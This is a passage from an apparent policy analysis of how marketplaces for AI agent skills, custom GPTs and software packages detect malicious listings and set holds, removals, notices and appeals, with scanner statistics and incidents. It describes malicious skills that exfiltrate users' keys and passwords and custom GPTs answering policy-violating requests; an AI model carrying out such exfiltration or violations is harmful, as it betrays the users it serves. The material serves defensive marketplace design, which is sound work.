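A scanner can do far better than the 1.6% precision in the worked example, even when malicious skills are rare. Of the *MalSkills* scanner's 620 flags, 400 were right and 220 were false alarms, a precision of 65%. The scanner probably missed some malicious skills in exchange for this precision, but nobody counted them.

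Its precision also varied between marketplaces. Reviewers confirmed 230 of its 252 flags on ClawHub, or 91%, but only 25 of 97 on Skills Directory, or 26%. Confirmed malicious skills were about one-eighth as common on Skills Directory, which alone would have lowered the precision there.

### Malicious skills in marketplaces that already scan

This doesn't mean that marketplaces could safely do without scanners. *MalSkills* found 262 malicious skills in marketplaces with security checks, 230 of them on ClawHub. The researchers reported all 400 confirmed cases and were still waiting for the marketplaces to respond when they published.

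About 90% of the 400 stole data. Etteib and colleagues describe similar cases. One skill, advertised as a secure way to back up credentials, uploaded the user's private keys to someone else. Another, advertised as a tool for preparing a software project for release, gathered every file likely to contain passwords and sent them out without asking for confirmation. A developer who ran it once would have exposed every secret in the project without seeing anything unusual.

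An earlier report from the security company Snyk, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), confirmed 76 malicious skills in a collection of 3,984 drawn mostly from ClawHub. Eight of the malicious skills were still available there when the report appeared in February. The researchers hadn't had time to review everything their tools flagged, so the true total was probably higher.

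These counts also give a rough idea of the base rate:

| Source | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |

All three figures are minimums because each team confirmed only skills that its own tools had flagged. The first dates from a time when attackers were uploading malicious skills to ClawHub in bulk. The 1% in the worked example is therefore plausible but may be too high for most marketplaces. If 0.3% of skills were malicious, about one in 200 of the Cisco scanner's flags would be right.

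Scanning can be worthwhile even if most flags are wrong, because a single malicious skill could empty a user's accounts.

### Cases on which experts disagree

All these precision figures assume that a careful person can tell whether a flag was right. Etteib and colleagues found that this is often difficult. Two reviewers with three and five years of experience in computer security examined 359 flagged skills, reading each one in full:

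| Reviewers' conclusion | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive or dual-use security tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

A dual-use tool can serve both attackers and defenders. Companies pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and those specialists need much the same software as criminals. The researchers put such tools in a separate category unless the tools attacked the person who installed them.

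The reported precision of 83% (131 of 158 flags) excludes dual-use tools and disputed cases. Counting the dual-use tools as correct flags raises it to 89%. Precision would be 36% if every dual-use and disputed case were a false alarm, and 92% if all of them were correct flags. How these cases are classified therefore affects precision more than any improvement to the detector is likely to.

Etteib and colleagues call the boundary "genuinely ambiguous" for offensive security tools and say that stricter or more lenient reviewers would have obtained a different precision. They don't report how many of the 121 disputes involved such tools, so many may have been about other kinds of skill.

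In one doubtful case that Koc and colleagues describe, ClawHub judged a browser skill malicious because it was advertised as able to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The person who installs the skill isn't the victim, and a developer might want it for testing. Koc and colleagues compare this with antivirus companies that block some unwanted programs without calling them malware. In another case, ClawHub labeled a remote control for Roku televisions suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had written it. The skill did control televisions, but it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram and didn't make this clear.

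The facts of the CAPTCHA case are not in dispute. ClawHub has to decide whether to distribute such tools, and a written rule on security tools would help with that more than a better scanner would.

Honest developers of security products are especially likely to get flagged without such a rule. Several of the 27 clear false alarms were skills that warned users about malware, and others contained fake passwords for testing whether a scanner could find them. A marketplace that automatically removed every flagged skill would remove some of the tools that protect its users from malicious ones.

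### Custom GPTs and the model underneath

Scanners of skills look for danger to the user. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether custom GPTs in OpenAI's store would break the company's usage policies when a user asked them to. Outsiders can't read a custom GPT's instructions, so the researchers had to judge it by its answers.

Researchers searched the GPT store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and found 782 GPTs. They sent each one five direct requests suited to its description and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge the answers. A GPT failed if any answer violated policy, and 459 of the 782 (58.7%) did. The failure rate was 98% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7% for cybersecurity ones.

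The researchers deliberately searched where they expected violations, so the 58.7% doesn't describe the store as a whole. One bad answer is also enough to fail a GPT, which magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. In the researchers' validation, the judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with a human on about one answer in 40. If it wrongly failed 2.5% of acceptable answers, a GPT that gave five acceptable answers would still have a 12% chance of failing.

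Human judges also had trouble. Three of the researchers agreed closely when judging answers to direct requests. When the request was part of a story or role-play, their agreement was barely better than chance, so they left such requests out of the main test.

The most interesting result concerns the cause of the violations. The researchers put the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, running the GPT-4 model without any customization, and could compare 688 cases:

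| | Base model complied | Base model violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Custom GPT complied** | 292 | 14 |
| **Custom GPT violated** | 34 | 348 |

Of the 382 custom GPTs that failed, 348 (91%) did so on requests that the base model, GPT-4, also failed. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The person who built a GPT may not be to blame for such a violation. One widely used GPT in the study offered to search and summarize documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when the researchers asked for one. Its builder had not advertised essay writing, and any student could have gotten an essay from ChatGPT directly. Removing the GPT would have punished the builder without preventing any cheating. OpenAI could have prevented some cheating by changing the model.

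When a GPT presents itself as the user's girlfriend, a matching answer from the base model doesn't show that the builder merely inherited the problem. OpenAI's policy at the time banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", which is a rule about what a GPT is for. A GPT whose builder gave it a romantic persona breaks that rule, but ChatGPT doesn't break it by playing along with one affectionate message. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that several romantic GPTs linked to outside services with similar chatbots, which the base model never did.

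A fair rule would hold builders responsible for what they chose, including the GPT's purpose, its instructions, its files and the audience they advertised to. OpenAI would be responsible for what its model does regardless of those choices. But builders can sometimes prevent inherited behavior by telling the GPT to refuse certain requests. Fourteen GPTs complied where the base model didn't, which suggests that customization can help, although some of those differences may be chance. It seems reasonable to expect such instructions from someone who sells homework help to students, but much less so from the builder of a document summarizer.

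Before a marketplace blames a builder for an answer, a useful check is to repeat the request on the base model. If the base model gives the same answer and nothing in the product invites the request, a rejection may be arbitrary even if it follows the rules as written, because the company's own assistant does the same thing. The check also works for skills and plugins, which depend on a model that their developers don't control.

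Rodriguez and colleagues sent their evidence to OpenAI, which told them to report each GPT separately through a public form. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs were gone from the store. Builders had designed some of the seven to simulate romantic partners, help students cheat or give teenagers sexual guidance.

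## Choosing the checks and the response to a finding

Scanners flag many more harmless listings than malicious ones, so a marketplace that removes whatever its scanner flags will mostly remove the wrong products. A better procedure treats a flag as evidence and saves people's time for the cases where a mistake would cost most:

1. Sort listings by what they can do: read data, change it, spend money or run code.
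2. Match the checks to that risk.
3. Combine the results into one estimate of how likely the listing is to be malicious.
4. Send uncertain cases to a person.
5. Choose the least severe response that contains the harm.
6. Check again after updates.

Browser-extension stores and package registries (where programmers share code) have used parts of this procedure for years. Their records show which steps work and which can go badly wrong.

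### Sorting listings by what they can do

The following tiers are one reasonable arrangement, not any marketplace's actual policy:

| What the listing can do | Checks before publication |
|---|---|
| Read data, with no way to send it elsewhere | Automated scan, with occasional random audits |
| Change data or send messages | Scan, plus a test of each tool on a dummy account |
| Delete things permanently or spend money | The same, plus a person's review and the user's confirmation at each use |
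| Run code or handle passwords | Scan and a trial run in a sealed environment, plus a person's review if either raises doubts |

A connector never quite qualifies for the top row, because its developer's server receives whatever the assistant sends it.

Tiers are useful only if they separate listings. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of ClawHub's skills for 12 kinds of powerful action and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could read, so a tier for "powerful" skills would hold most of the registry. Narrower categories work better, since 58% of the skills mentioned running commands, 25% combined four or more kinds of action, and 1.6% mentioned destructive actions. Spending ten minutes on each skill that mentioned running commands would still take about 6,200 hours. That is a year's work for three people, which a large company could staff but a volunteer registry could not.

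Developers' declarations help little with the sorting. Of the nearly 154,000 matches Xiong and Zhang found, only 450 came from permissions the developer had formally declared. The rest were inferred from patterns in the text and can be wrong. A marketplace could get better declarations if the assistant granted each skill only the permissions it declares, since a developer who left one out would soon notice.

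Google applies tiers more loosely to Chrome extensions. All submissions go through the same system, but according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, reviewers may examine new developers, new extensions, requests for dangerous permissions and significant code changes more closely.

### Combining signals

Suppose 0.3% of new skills are malicious, so the odds against malice are about 332 to 1. A scanner flags 85% of malicious skills and 8.5% of harmless ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of malice by ten, raising the probability to 2.9%. If malicious skills are three times as likely as harmless ones to come from new accounts, a flagged skill from a new account has an 8.3% probability of being malicious. The probability for an unflagged skill falls to about 0.05%, ignoring account age.

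This multiplication works only if the signals are independent. Two scanners that both react to the same password request provide little more evidence than one. Scanners can also repeat the same mistake because they rely on a shared source. In May 2026 OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, withdrew 157 reports of malicious packages, many of them about MCP servers and AI tools. According to daily.dev, Amazon's automated scanner had sent its findings straight into the database without human validation, and other security tools then repeated them. A marketplace that consulted four of those tools could have counted one false alarm four times.

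OSV's record for one of the affected packages, *MAL-2026-4628* (2026), lists as evidence that the package's installer ran a download command, read the user's account name and started other programs. Plenty of ordinary software does the same. OSV withdrew the report after a week.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. Holzbauer and colleagues found that most alarming skills look ordinary once someone reads the surrounding project, so a marketplace should check the project before asking a person to review the skill.

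### When to allow, hold or block

To turn a probability into a decision, the marketplace has to say how bad each mistake would be. Let a wrongful block cost 1 and a missed malicious listing cost 50. The comparison is the same as for copyright notices: if p is the probability of malice, allowing costs 50p on average and blocking costs 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when

50p > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/51, which is about 2%.

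At exactly that point, 50 of every 51 blocked listings would be harmless, which is a harsh bargain for their developers.

A short hold is often a better option. Suppose a hold costs 0.1, for the reviewer's time and the delay, and that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Holding then costs 0.1 whatever the probability:

| Probability of malice | Cost of allowing | Cost of holding | Cost of blocking | Best choice |
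|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.999 | Allow |
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.97 | Hold |
| 50% | 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Hold |
| 95% | 47.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Block |

Holding a skill has a lower expected loss than allowing it when 50p is more than 0.1, so when p is above 0.2%. Holding also has a lower expected loss than blocking when 1 − p is more than 0.1, so when p is below 90%. The marketplace would therefore hold both flagged skills in the earlier example, at 2.9% and 8.3%, whereas without that option it would have blocked them.

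The figure of 50 is a judgment, and people who disagree about how strict to be may in fact disagree about this number. The threshold for blocking would be 9% if a missed violation were weighted at only 10, and 0.2% if it were weighted at 500.

### How errors, queues and installs change the limits

Reviewers make mistakes. If they clear a share m of malicious listings and block a share w of harmless ones, a hold that costs h has an expected cost of h + 50pm + (1 − p)w. Comparing this with the other two options gives new limits:

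| Assumption | A hold is best between |
|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, hold costs 0.1 | 0.2% and 90% |
| Reviewer clears 10% of malicious listings and blocks 5% of harmless ones | 0.33% and 14% |
| The same, but two reviewers must both clear a listing, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.6% and 50% |
| Perfect reviewer, but a longer queue raises the cost to 0.5 | 1% and 50% |
| Perfect reviewer, but a missed violation costs 5,000 | 0.002% and 90% |

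The upper limit falls sharply in the second row because a mistaken clearance does so much harm. Above 14%, blocking outright is better than relying on a reviewer who misses one malicious listing in ten. A second, independent review makes the hold worthwhile over a much wider range but doubles the work.

The lower limit is more useful in the row for the longer queue. Listings between 0.2% and 1% needed a hold when the queue was short, but with the longer queue they should go live without one. The formula overstates how far the upper limit falls, because delaying a malicious listing harms nobody.

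Queues can grow quickly. If a marketplace receives 700 new listings a day and 140 of them each need ten minutes of human review, that is about 23 hours of work, enough for three reviewers working eight-hour days. With two reviewers, 44 listings are left over every day, and after a month a new listing that needs review waits about two weeks. In April 2026, Benz (2026) told Chrome developers in *PSA* that a surge of new extensions was causing longer waits for new submissions and updates. A marketplace with a growing queue has to hire more reviewers or hold fewer listings for human review.

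Blocking a safe plugin and allowing a malicious one both do more harm when the plugin has more installs. If both harms grow by the same proportion, the threshold for blocking stays the same. Updates are different because people can keep using the old version while a reviewer checks the new one. Holding an update to a popular plugin therefore does little harm, while releasing a malicious one could do 5,000 units of harm. Holding is justified once the chance that an update is malicious exceeds 0.002%, so the marketplace should briefly hold every update to a popular plugin.

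Harm can build up within hours. In 2026, someone used a stolen login to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked those versions.

### Why registry administrators want almost no false alarms

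Interviews with PyPI's administrators seem at first to contradict a threshold of 2%. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) reports that the administrators considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high. They wanted a rate of at most 0.001% for checks after publication, and an even lower rate for checks that block publication. They accepted that a scanner would miss some malware, but insisted that developers must be able to appeal any automatic block.

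The 2% is the chance that a particular listing is malicious, whereas the 0.001% is the share of harmless packages that a scanner flags. A marketplace could use the 2% threshold and still have a tiny false-positive rate if very few harmless listings look that suspicious.

The administrators' standard makes sense given their workload. PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week, and an administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. Removing about 20 malicious packages a week, at a minute each, already took up that time. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have added another 20 false alerts a week. The tools that Vu and colleagues tested flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. The administrators also thought that most malicious packages reached almost nobody, which implies a much lower weight for a miss than 50. Only three people gave interviews, one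 of them an outside academic, so these views may not be typical of other registries.

Detectors have improved since. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, and it flagged about two and a half malicious packages and two harmless ones a day. Its target false-positive rate of 0.1% was ten times the rate the administrators had rejected, but at a minute per alert, review would take about half an hour a week. At a software company that used only 1,596 packages, the same detector could run at a target of 10% and still raise just over one false alarm a day. The acceptable rate depends on how many products the scanner covers and who has to read the alerts.

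Even a precise detector can repeatedly misjudge the same kind of developer. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, and reviewers confirmed 113. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demos uploaded as tests, and the other six were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday". If flagged packages had been blocked automatically, most of the wrongful blocks would have affected people who were trying things out.

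Until 2024, PyPI's administrators could do little about a malicious project except delete it, which was nearly impossible to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a reversible alternative, a new status that stops people from installing a project and its owner from changing it, but deletes nothing. In about four months, administrators quarantined some 140 projects and released one, whose owner had removed deliberately unreadable code that broke the rules. The low number of releases suggests that the administrators chose carefully, although nobody audited the projects they deleted.

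In 2025, PyPI received over 2,000 malware reports and dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days (PyPI, 2025). A marketplace with paid staff should be able to keep most security holds that short.

### Choosing the mildest response that works

Once a reviewer finds a problem, the marketplace can choose from a range of responses:

| Response | Harm it prevents | Cost to an innocent developer |
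|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Some, since many users install anyway | Lost users, and some damage to reputation |
| Loss of one tool or permission | Anything done through that tool | Small, unless the product depends on it |
| Held update | Anything new in the update | Small, while the old version works |
| Block on new installs | Harm to future users | Lost growth, but existing users stay |
| Delisting | The same, and nobody can find the page | Lost growth, with no public explanation |
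| Removal from users' devices | Future harm to existing users | Most of the audience at once |
| Account ban | Harm from the developer's other products | Possibly the whole business |

A harsher response is worth choosing over a milder one when

p × extra harm prevented > (1 − p) × extra cost to an innocent developer.

A finding can justify disabling a plugin immediately without justifying a ban on its developer. Suppose a suspicious plugin would do 50 units of harm if the suspicion is correct, 10 to future users and 40 to people who already have it. Blocking new installs would prevent the 10 but do 0.3 units of harm to an innocent developer, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is correct is above 2.9%. Disabling the plugin on users' devices would prevent the other 40 but do 2 more units of harm to an innocent developer, so it is justified above 4.8%. If a ban would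 prevent only 5 more units of harm and do 10 more to an innocent developer, the marketplace needs to be at least 67% sure.

The right response also depends on when the harm occurs. The malware in LiteLLM stole users' passwords during installation, so removing it a day later would not have undone the theft. Those users needed to be told to change their passwords.

Google's steps for Chrome extensions broadly follow this logic. For a minor violation in a published extension, the developer gets a warning and usually 7 to 30 days to fix it, while the extension stays available. For a more serious violation, Google immediately removes the extension from the store, but installed copies keep working. If the problem remains for several weeks, Chrome disables those copies, but users can turn them back on. If the extension is malware, Chrome disables it on every device and users can't turn it back on.

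Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, separates these steps even more clearly. According to Mozilla's *What does review rejection mean to users?*, people who already have a rejected extension notice no change. To affect those users, Mozilla must issue a separate block, either a "soft" one that they can override or a "hard" one that they can't. Under Mozilla's *Add-ons Blocking Process*, a block may cover only the affected versions of an extension. Quarantine on PyPI, as first built, covered the whole project. Its designer accepted that quarantining an established package over a bad release would also cut people off from its good releases, and postponed a narrower version because such cases were rare.

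When a store acts on a finding, the notice users see should match that finding. In August 2026 GoFullPage, a screenshot tool with over 11 million users, disappeared from Google's store, and some browsers disabled it with a warning that it might be unsafe. Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026) reports the developer's explanation that the takedown was an overreach in a copyright dispute. If so, users got a safety warning about a legal disagreement. Under Google's published steps, an ordinary takedown would not disable installed copies for several weeks, so it isn't clear why some people lost the tool at once.

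Account bans need the most caution because they penalize products that nobody has examined. Under Google's *Repeat Abuse* policy, a suspension can extend to related developer accounts and, in extreme cases, to other Google services.

### Acting before telling the developer

Most developers should hear about a problem before their product is removed. Removal without notice makes sense if serious harm is under way or imminent, and if a warning would give a dishonest developer time to do more harm. For example, a developer who is stealing passwords could use three days' notice to steal more.

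Google doesn't tell developers when it takes down malware, and it withholds the details to avoid helping them do further harm. Mozilla may contact a developer whose problem looks fixable and allow three days for a reply, but it usually blocks without contacting the developer if the violation seems intentional or severe enough.

An emergency removal can harm an innocent developer. In February 2025 Microsoft removed Material Theme – Free, a color theme for the VS Code programming editor with 3.9 million installs, and uninstalled it from users' computers. Outside researchers had reported malicious code, and SC Media cites a member of the VS Code team who said that Microsoft's own researchers had confirmed the report and found more suspicious code. Microsoft also banned the developer, which took down extensions with 13.2 million installs in total. Two weeks later it restored the theme and apologized,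 according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*.

An emergency removal should lapse after a few days unless someone confirms it. Staff make these decisions quickly and on incomplete evidence, and once the listing is gone they have little reason to look again. The developer may not know what the accusation is and can't do much to speed up the investigation. An expiry date forces the marketplace to finish it. PyPI's slowest case suggests that four days is a realistic limit.

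Unlike the copyright timetable, this deadline applies to the marketplace's own reviewers, who can meet it by examining the evidence. They can confirm a removal without proving guilt if they find that malice is still likely enough to justify it. If nobody confirms the removal, the case should return to the ordinary procedure, where a reviewer can still choose a milder response, such as reopening the plugin without the disputed tool.

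The Microsoft case also shows why the second reviewer should start from the files rather than from the first reviewer's conclusion. Microsoft's researchers had already endorsed the outside report, so a deadline alone might have changed nothing. Mozilla requires a second administrator to approve any block that affects more than about 100,000 daily users, according to its *AMO Blocklist*. This adds little delay, since Mozilla updates Firefox's blocklist only every six hours anyway.

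### Updates and tools that run elsewhere

Approving one version is weak evidence that later versions are safe. SecurityWeek describes a Chrome extension with over 300,000 installs that researchers caught in December 2025 copying people's conversations with ChatGPT. Google removed it from its store, but it was back by August 2026. Its July version was clean, apparently to build a trustworthy history. An update about two weeks later added 21 lines to a single file and introduced a new way to make money from users.

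A check triggered by large code changes could easily miss a change of 21 lines. A better trigger would be what the change lets the product do, such as contacting a new address or reading a new kind of data. A developer with a previous serious violation should also get closer review for much longer than two weeks.

Waiting to install new releases is an easy defense. PyPI recommends that programmers set their tools to ignore any release less than three days old, and GitHub now applies a three-day delay to routine updates by default, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. Such a delay would have kept people from installing the malicious versions of LiteLLM. But urgent security fixes need an exception, which an attacker could try to exploit by calling an update urgent. Someone also has to examine the new version during the delay. PyPI received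 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and if everybody waited, fewer people would be able to notice a problem.

Some marketplaces list skills whose files are stored in somebody else's GitHub project. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that an attacker could have taken over, affecting 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installs. A marketplace can prevent this by approving one exact version, identified by its fingerprint, and refusing to deliver anything else.

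It can't do that with the program behind a connector. Holding an update to a connector's tool definitions, as OpenAI does, can also break a plugin even if the update was harmless. OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved definition until the new one is live, and if a developer forgets, the plugin will stop working during the hold.

Unannounced tests can cover part of the gap. OpenAI asks developers to keep the test account from the original review available for later reviews. Reviewers could log in at random times, repeat the old test cases and plant a fake password in the sample data to see whether anyone tries to use it. A dishonest developer might recognize the test account and behave well whenever reviewers use it, so some tests should use accounts that look like they belong to ordinary customers.

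### New accounts and reports from rivals

Attackers can open new accounts as fast as a marketplace closes them. In one spam campaign, over 250 new accounts published more than 1,500 projects on PyPI. PyPI responded by refusing all email addresses from inbox.ru, the provider the spammers had used. During an earlier malware campaign, it stopped all new registrations and new projects for about ten hours, according to The Record's *Popular PyPI site for developers temporarily blocks functions due to malware campaign*.

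Such blanket rules stop an attack quickly but also turn away every honest newcomer, so they should be kept in place only briefly. PyPI had also barred Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which millions of people use. It accepted them again in 2026 after it introduced a better check of each address's reputation.

Limiting how much a new account can do is fairer than refusing the account. In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (2026) announced a default limit of two extensions per publisher, which rises with the quality and use of their extensions. Most requests for a higher limit get an immediate answer. The limit makes publishing hundreds of bad extensions much harder and doesn't affect a publisher with one good one.

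Reports from outsiders need similar limits, because a developer may try to get a rival's listing hidden. PyPI accepts malware reports only from logged-in users, and OpenClaw's rules say it may act against the accounts of people who abuse ClawHub's reports. When PyPI planned to let reports trigger an automatic quarantine, it proposed counting at most one report from all ordinary users combined and requiring at least one more from a security researcher it had approved. Extra reports from fake accounts would therefore have no effect.

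The scheme is vulnerable when two researchers rely on the same scanner or database, because they will repeat the same false alarm, as the OSV episode suggests. A marketplace should count them as one source. PyPI has since started using automatic quarantine. Reports from trusted researchers triggered it for Telnyx, another package compromised in 2026, after three hours and 42 minutes. That was over an hour longer than the quarantine of LiteLLM had taken, because the system can act only when enough reports have arrived.

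### Rules that protect the platform's own products

The 2% threshold assumes that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful block. For a rule that mainly protects the marketplace's income, a miss might do only half as much harm as a wrongful block. Blocking is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 67%, and even a hold is worthwhile only above 20%, so a vague suspicion that a plugin contains a sales link should not delay it.

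Some rules mix the two purposes. Since August 2026, Google has banned Chrome extensions built to bypass the safeguards or usage restrictions of AI services, as Android Authority reports. A safeguard may stop a chatbot from helping someone hurt people, while a usage restriction may only limit how many free messages a user gets. Google, which sells AI services itself, could apply the strict threshold to extensions that bypass safeguards and the lenient one to those that bypass usage restrictions.

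Accurate enforcement doesn't help when the dispute is about the rule itself. At the end of August 2026, Google removed every extension that still used an older format called Manifest V2. According to a post on a rival browser's forum, *Google removes all MV2 extensions from web store* (2026), these included the ad blocker uBlock Origin. Anyone can check which format an extension uses, so there were probably no false positives. But Google earns most of its money from advertising, and a low error rate won't reassure people who suspect its motives. A rule like this never justifies an emergency removal, and it should come with long notice, a published justification and the same treatment for the company's own products.

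### Strict gates or limits on the agent

There is a good case for strict gatekeeping. Stolen passwords and money are hard to recover, and most users can't judge whether a skill is safe. They also get little help from each other, since 78% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang studied had no stars or comments. A serious review before publication also makes every attempt take more effort for an attacker. Such review is most practical when a few products account for most of the use. On ClawHub, the top 1% of skills had 21% of the downloads, and reviewing each of those top skills for ten minutes would take about 110 hours.

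The alternative is to list almost anything and restrict what the agent may do with it. The assistant could run each skill in a sealed environment, keep passwords out of its reach and ask the user before it sends a message or spends money. These limits don't depend on recognizing malice, and they still apply to code that changes after approval, which a review before publication can't check. Xiong and Zhang favor layering such protections and using scanners to decide what people review first, rather than to block listings automatically.

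Limits also have drawbacks. Many skills need to run commands to be useful, and people who see a confirmation box 20 times a day stop reading it. A skill can also do harm with permissions it needs. One that sorts a user's email has to read it, and if it is also allowed to send email, it can forward a private message to a stranger.

If limits on the agent reduce the harm from a missed malicious listing from 50 to 5, the threshold in the blocking formula rises from 2% to 17%, and a hold becomes worthwhile at 2% instead of 0.2%. Better limits would therefore spare many honest developers a hold or a rejection. For a skill that only reads a few chosen files, open listing with firm limits seems the better policy. For one that moves money or handles passwords, no limit reduces the potential harm much without making the product useless, so a person should review it first.

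## Giving reasons and running appeals

Even a marketplace that uses holds sparingly will sometimes hold or remove a safe product. The mistake does little harm if the developer can correct it within a day or two. That requires knowing what the marketplace found and reaching someone who can change the decision, but several developers on OpenAI's forum could do neither.

### A notice that the developer can answer

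Suppose an update to Acme Notes adds a field called updated_since to its search tool, so that users can search only the notes changed after a certain date. A scanner takes the word "updated" as a sign that the tool edits notes, which would contradict its read-only label, and automatically holds the change. The finding is a false positive. A notice like this would let the developer show it:

| Part of the notice | Wording |
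|---|---|
| Decision | We have put a hold on the new definition of your tool search_notes. Users still have the old definition, and the rest of your plugin works as before. |
| Rule | Tool rule 4: a tool labeled read-only must not change a user's data. |
| Version | We scanned the definition on December 1, 2026, at 14:05 UTC, and attach a copy. |
| Evidence | The new field updated_since suggests that the tool can edit notes. We have not seen it edit any. |
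| Automation | A scanner found this and placed the hold. No person has looked at it yet. |
| What you can do | If the finding is wrong, reply and tell us what the field does. If it is right, correct the label and request a new scan. You can do both, and a correction will not cancel your appeal. |
| Deadlines | A person will decide within two working days of your reply. If nobody has confirmed the hold by December 4, we will lift it. You can appeal until June 1, 2027. |
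| Other routes | If you are in the EU, you may also be able to go to a certified outside body or a court. |

The developer can answer this in one sentence by explaining that the field filters results by date. An email that mentioned only a wrong annotation, like the one an OpenAI developer received after a fourth rejection, would not tell them which tool had the problem. The developer needs the copy of the definition because they may have changed the server since the scan. The evidence also separates what the scanner detected from what it inferred, so the developer knows which to dispute.

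Such a notice takes little work to produce when a scanner made the finding, because the system already stores nearly all of this information. Human reviewers would have to fill in a short form for each rejection, which might add a minute or two.

### What to withhold from attackers

A detailed notice can also help a dishonest developer, who may change the one line that the scanner caught and leave the rest of the attack in place. To limit this, the marketplace can withhold the scanner's rules, scores and thresholds, but it should still name the file or tool and the suspicious behavior. It can usually withhold the name of a person who reported the listing, but it should pass on the substance of the report.

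Suppose a reviewer planted a fake password in a test account for Acme Notes, and a stranger later tried to log in with it. The marketplace shouldn't tell the developer which account it was. It could say that someone outside the marketplace tried to log in during the last week of November with a password available only to the plugin. An honest developer can then search that week's server logs and may discover a break-in. A developer who stole the password would learn that the marketplace had noticed the theft, but not which customer account was a test.

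Secrecy protects some review methods better than others. Several research teams ran Cisco's scanner on skills they chose. An attacker can do the same before submitting a skill, so hiding what such a scanner flagged achieves little. Test accounts and unannounced checks, however, lose their value once attackers recognize them.

Sometimes the marketplace can't safely give any evidence, for example while it is tracing other accounts in the same attack. It should then name the rule, say that it is withholding evidence and set a date for giving fuller reasons. In the meantime, the person deciding the appeal should see the whole file. This is a poor substitute for the developer's own answer, because the reviewer may miss an innocent explanation. The marketplace should therefore withhold the evidence only for as long as the investigation requires.

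### Whether explanations prevent repeat violations

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals was associated with lower odds that the same users' later posts would be removed. Explanations written by bots did about as well as those written by human moderators, which is encouraging for a marketplace whose staff can't write every notice.

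Moderators chose which removals to explain, however, and they may have favored users who seemed willing to learn. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, Matias (2019) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment on r/science, a large Reddit community. Some discussions opened with the community's rules and others did not. Posting the rules raised newcomers' compliance by more than eight percentage points and their participation by about 70%. Newcomers saw the rules before any violation, so the experiment tests clear rules more than clear rejections, but it suggests that clear rules need not discourage people from participating.

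Both results may transfer poorly to software, because a newcomer who posts an off-topic joke has little in common with a developer who hides password-stealing code in a skill. Fewer repeat rejections might also mean that some developers have learned to evade the scanner, so a test of notices needs the follow-up audit described earlier.

### Who decides, and what they see first

The easiest appeal to run goes back to whoever made the decision. That person knows the case, and a short explanation may settle it. User Rights, a Berlin body that hears disputes over social media decisions, starts by passing the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before User Rights rules. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases ended this way. The share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another.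 Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Some platforms may give in simply to save effort, so these reversals don't all prove mistakes, but they do show that many disputes can end without a full appeal.

If the first reviewer upholds the decision, someone else should take over the appeal, because people tend to defend their own judgments. The second reviewer shouldn't report to a manager whose performance figures get worse with every reversal. An outside specialist costs more and takes longer, but is worth paying for when the marketplace bans an account or removes a plugin that competes with one of its own products.

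Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer prevents them from copying it. But a reviewer who knows nothing about the finding may overlook the one harmful line in a long skill. The marketplace can avoid both problems by asking the reviewer a neutral question, such as "Does search_notes change the user's data?" The reviewer records an answer, then reads the original finding and the developer's reply, and can change their answer. This takes longer than reading the file once, so it makes most sense for removals and bans.

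### Deadlines and whether the listing stays up

Developers need a long time limit for filing an appeal, and marketplaces need a short one for deciding it. A developer may be on vacation when the notice arrives or find important evidence weeks later, and a late appeal does the marketplace little harm. But a plugin that is offline for two months awaiting a decision may lose its users for good.

The marketplace also has to decide what happens if it misses its own deadline. For a disputed label or checkout link, it can restore the listing automatically. A listing suspected of stealing passwords should go to a more senior reviewer instead. Either way, the marketplace should record the missed deadline separately, not as a corrected error.

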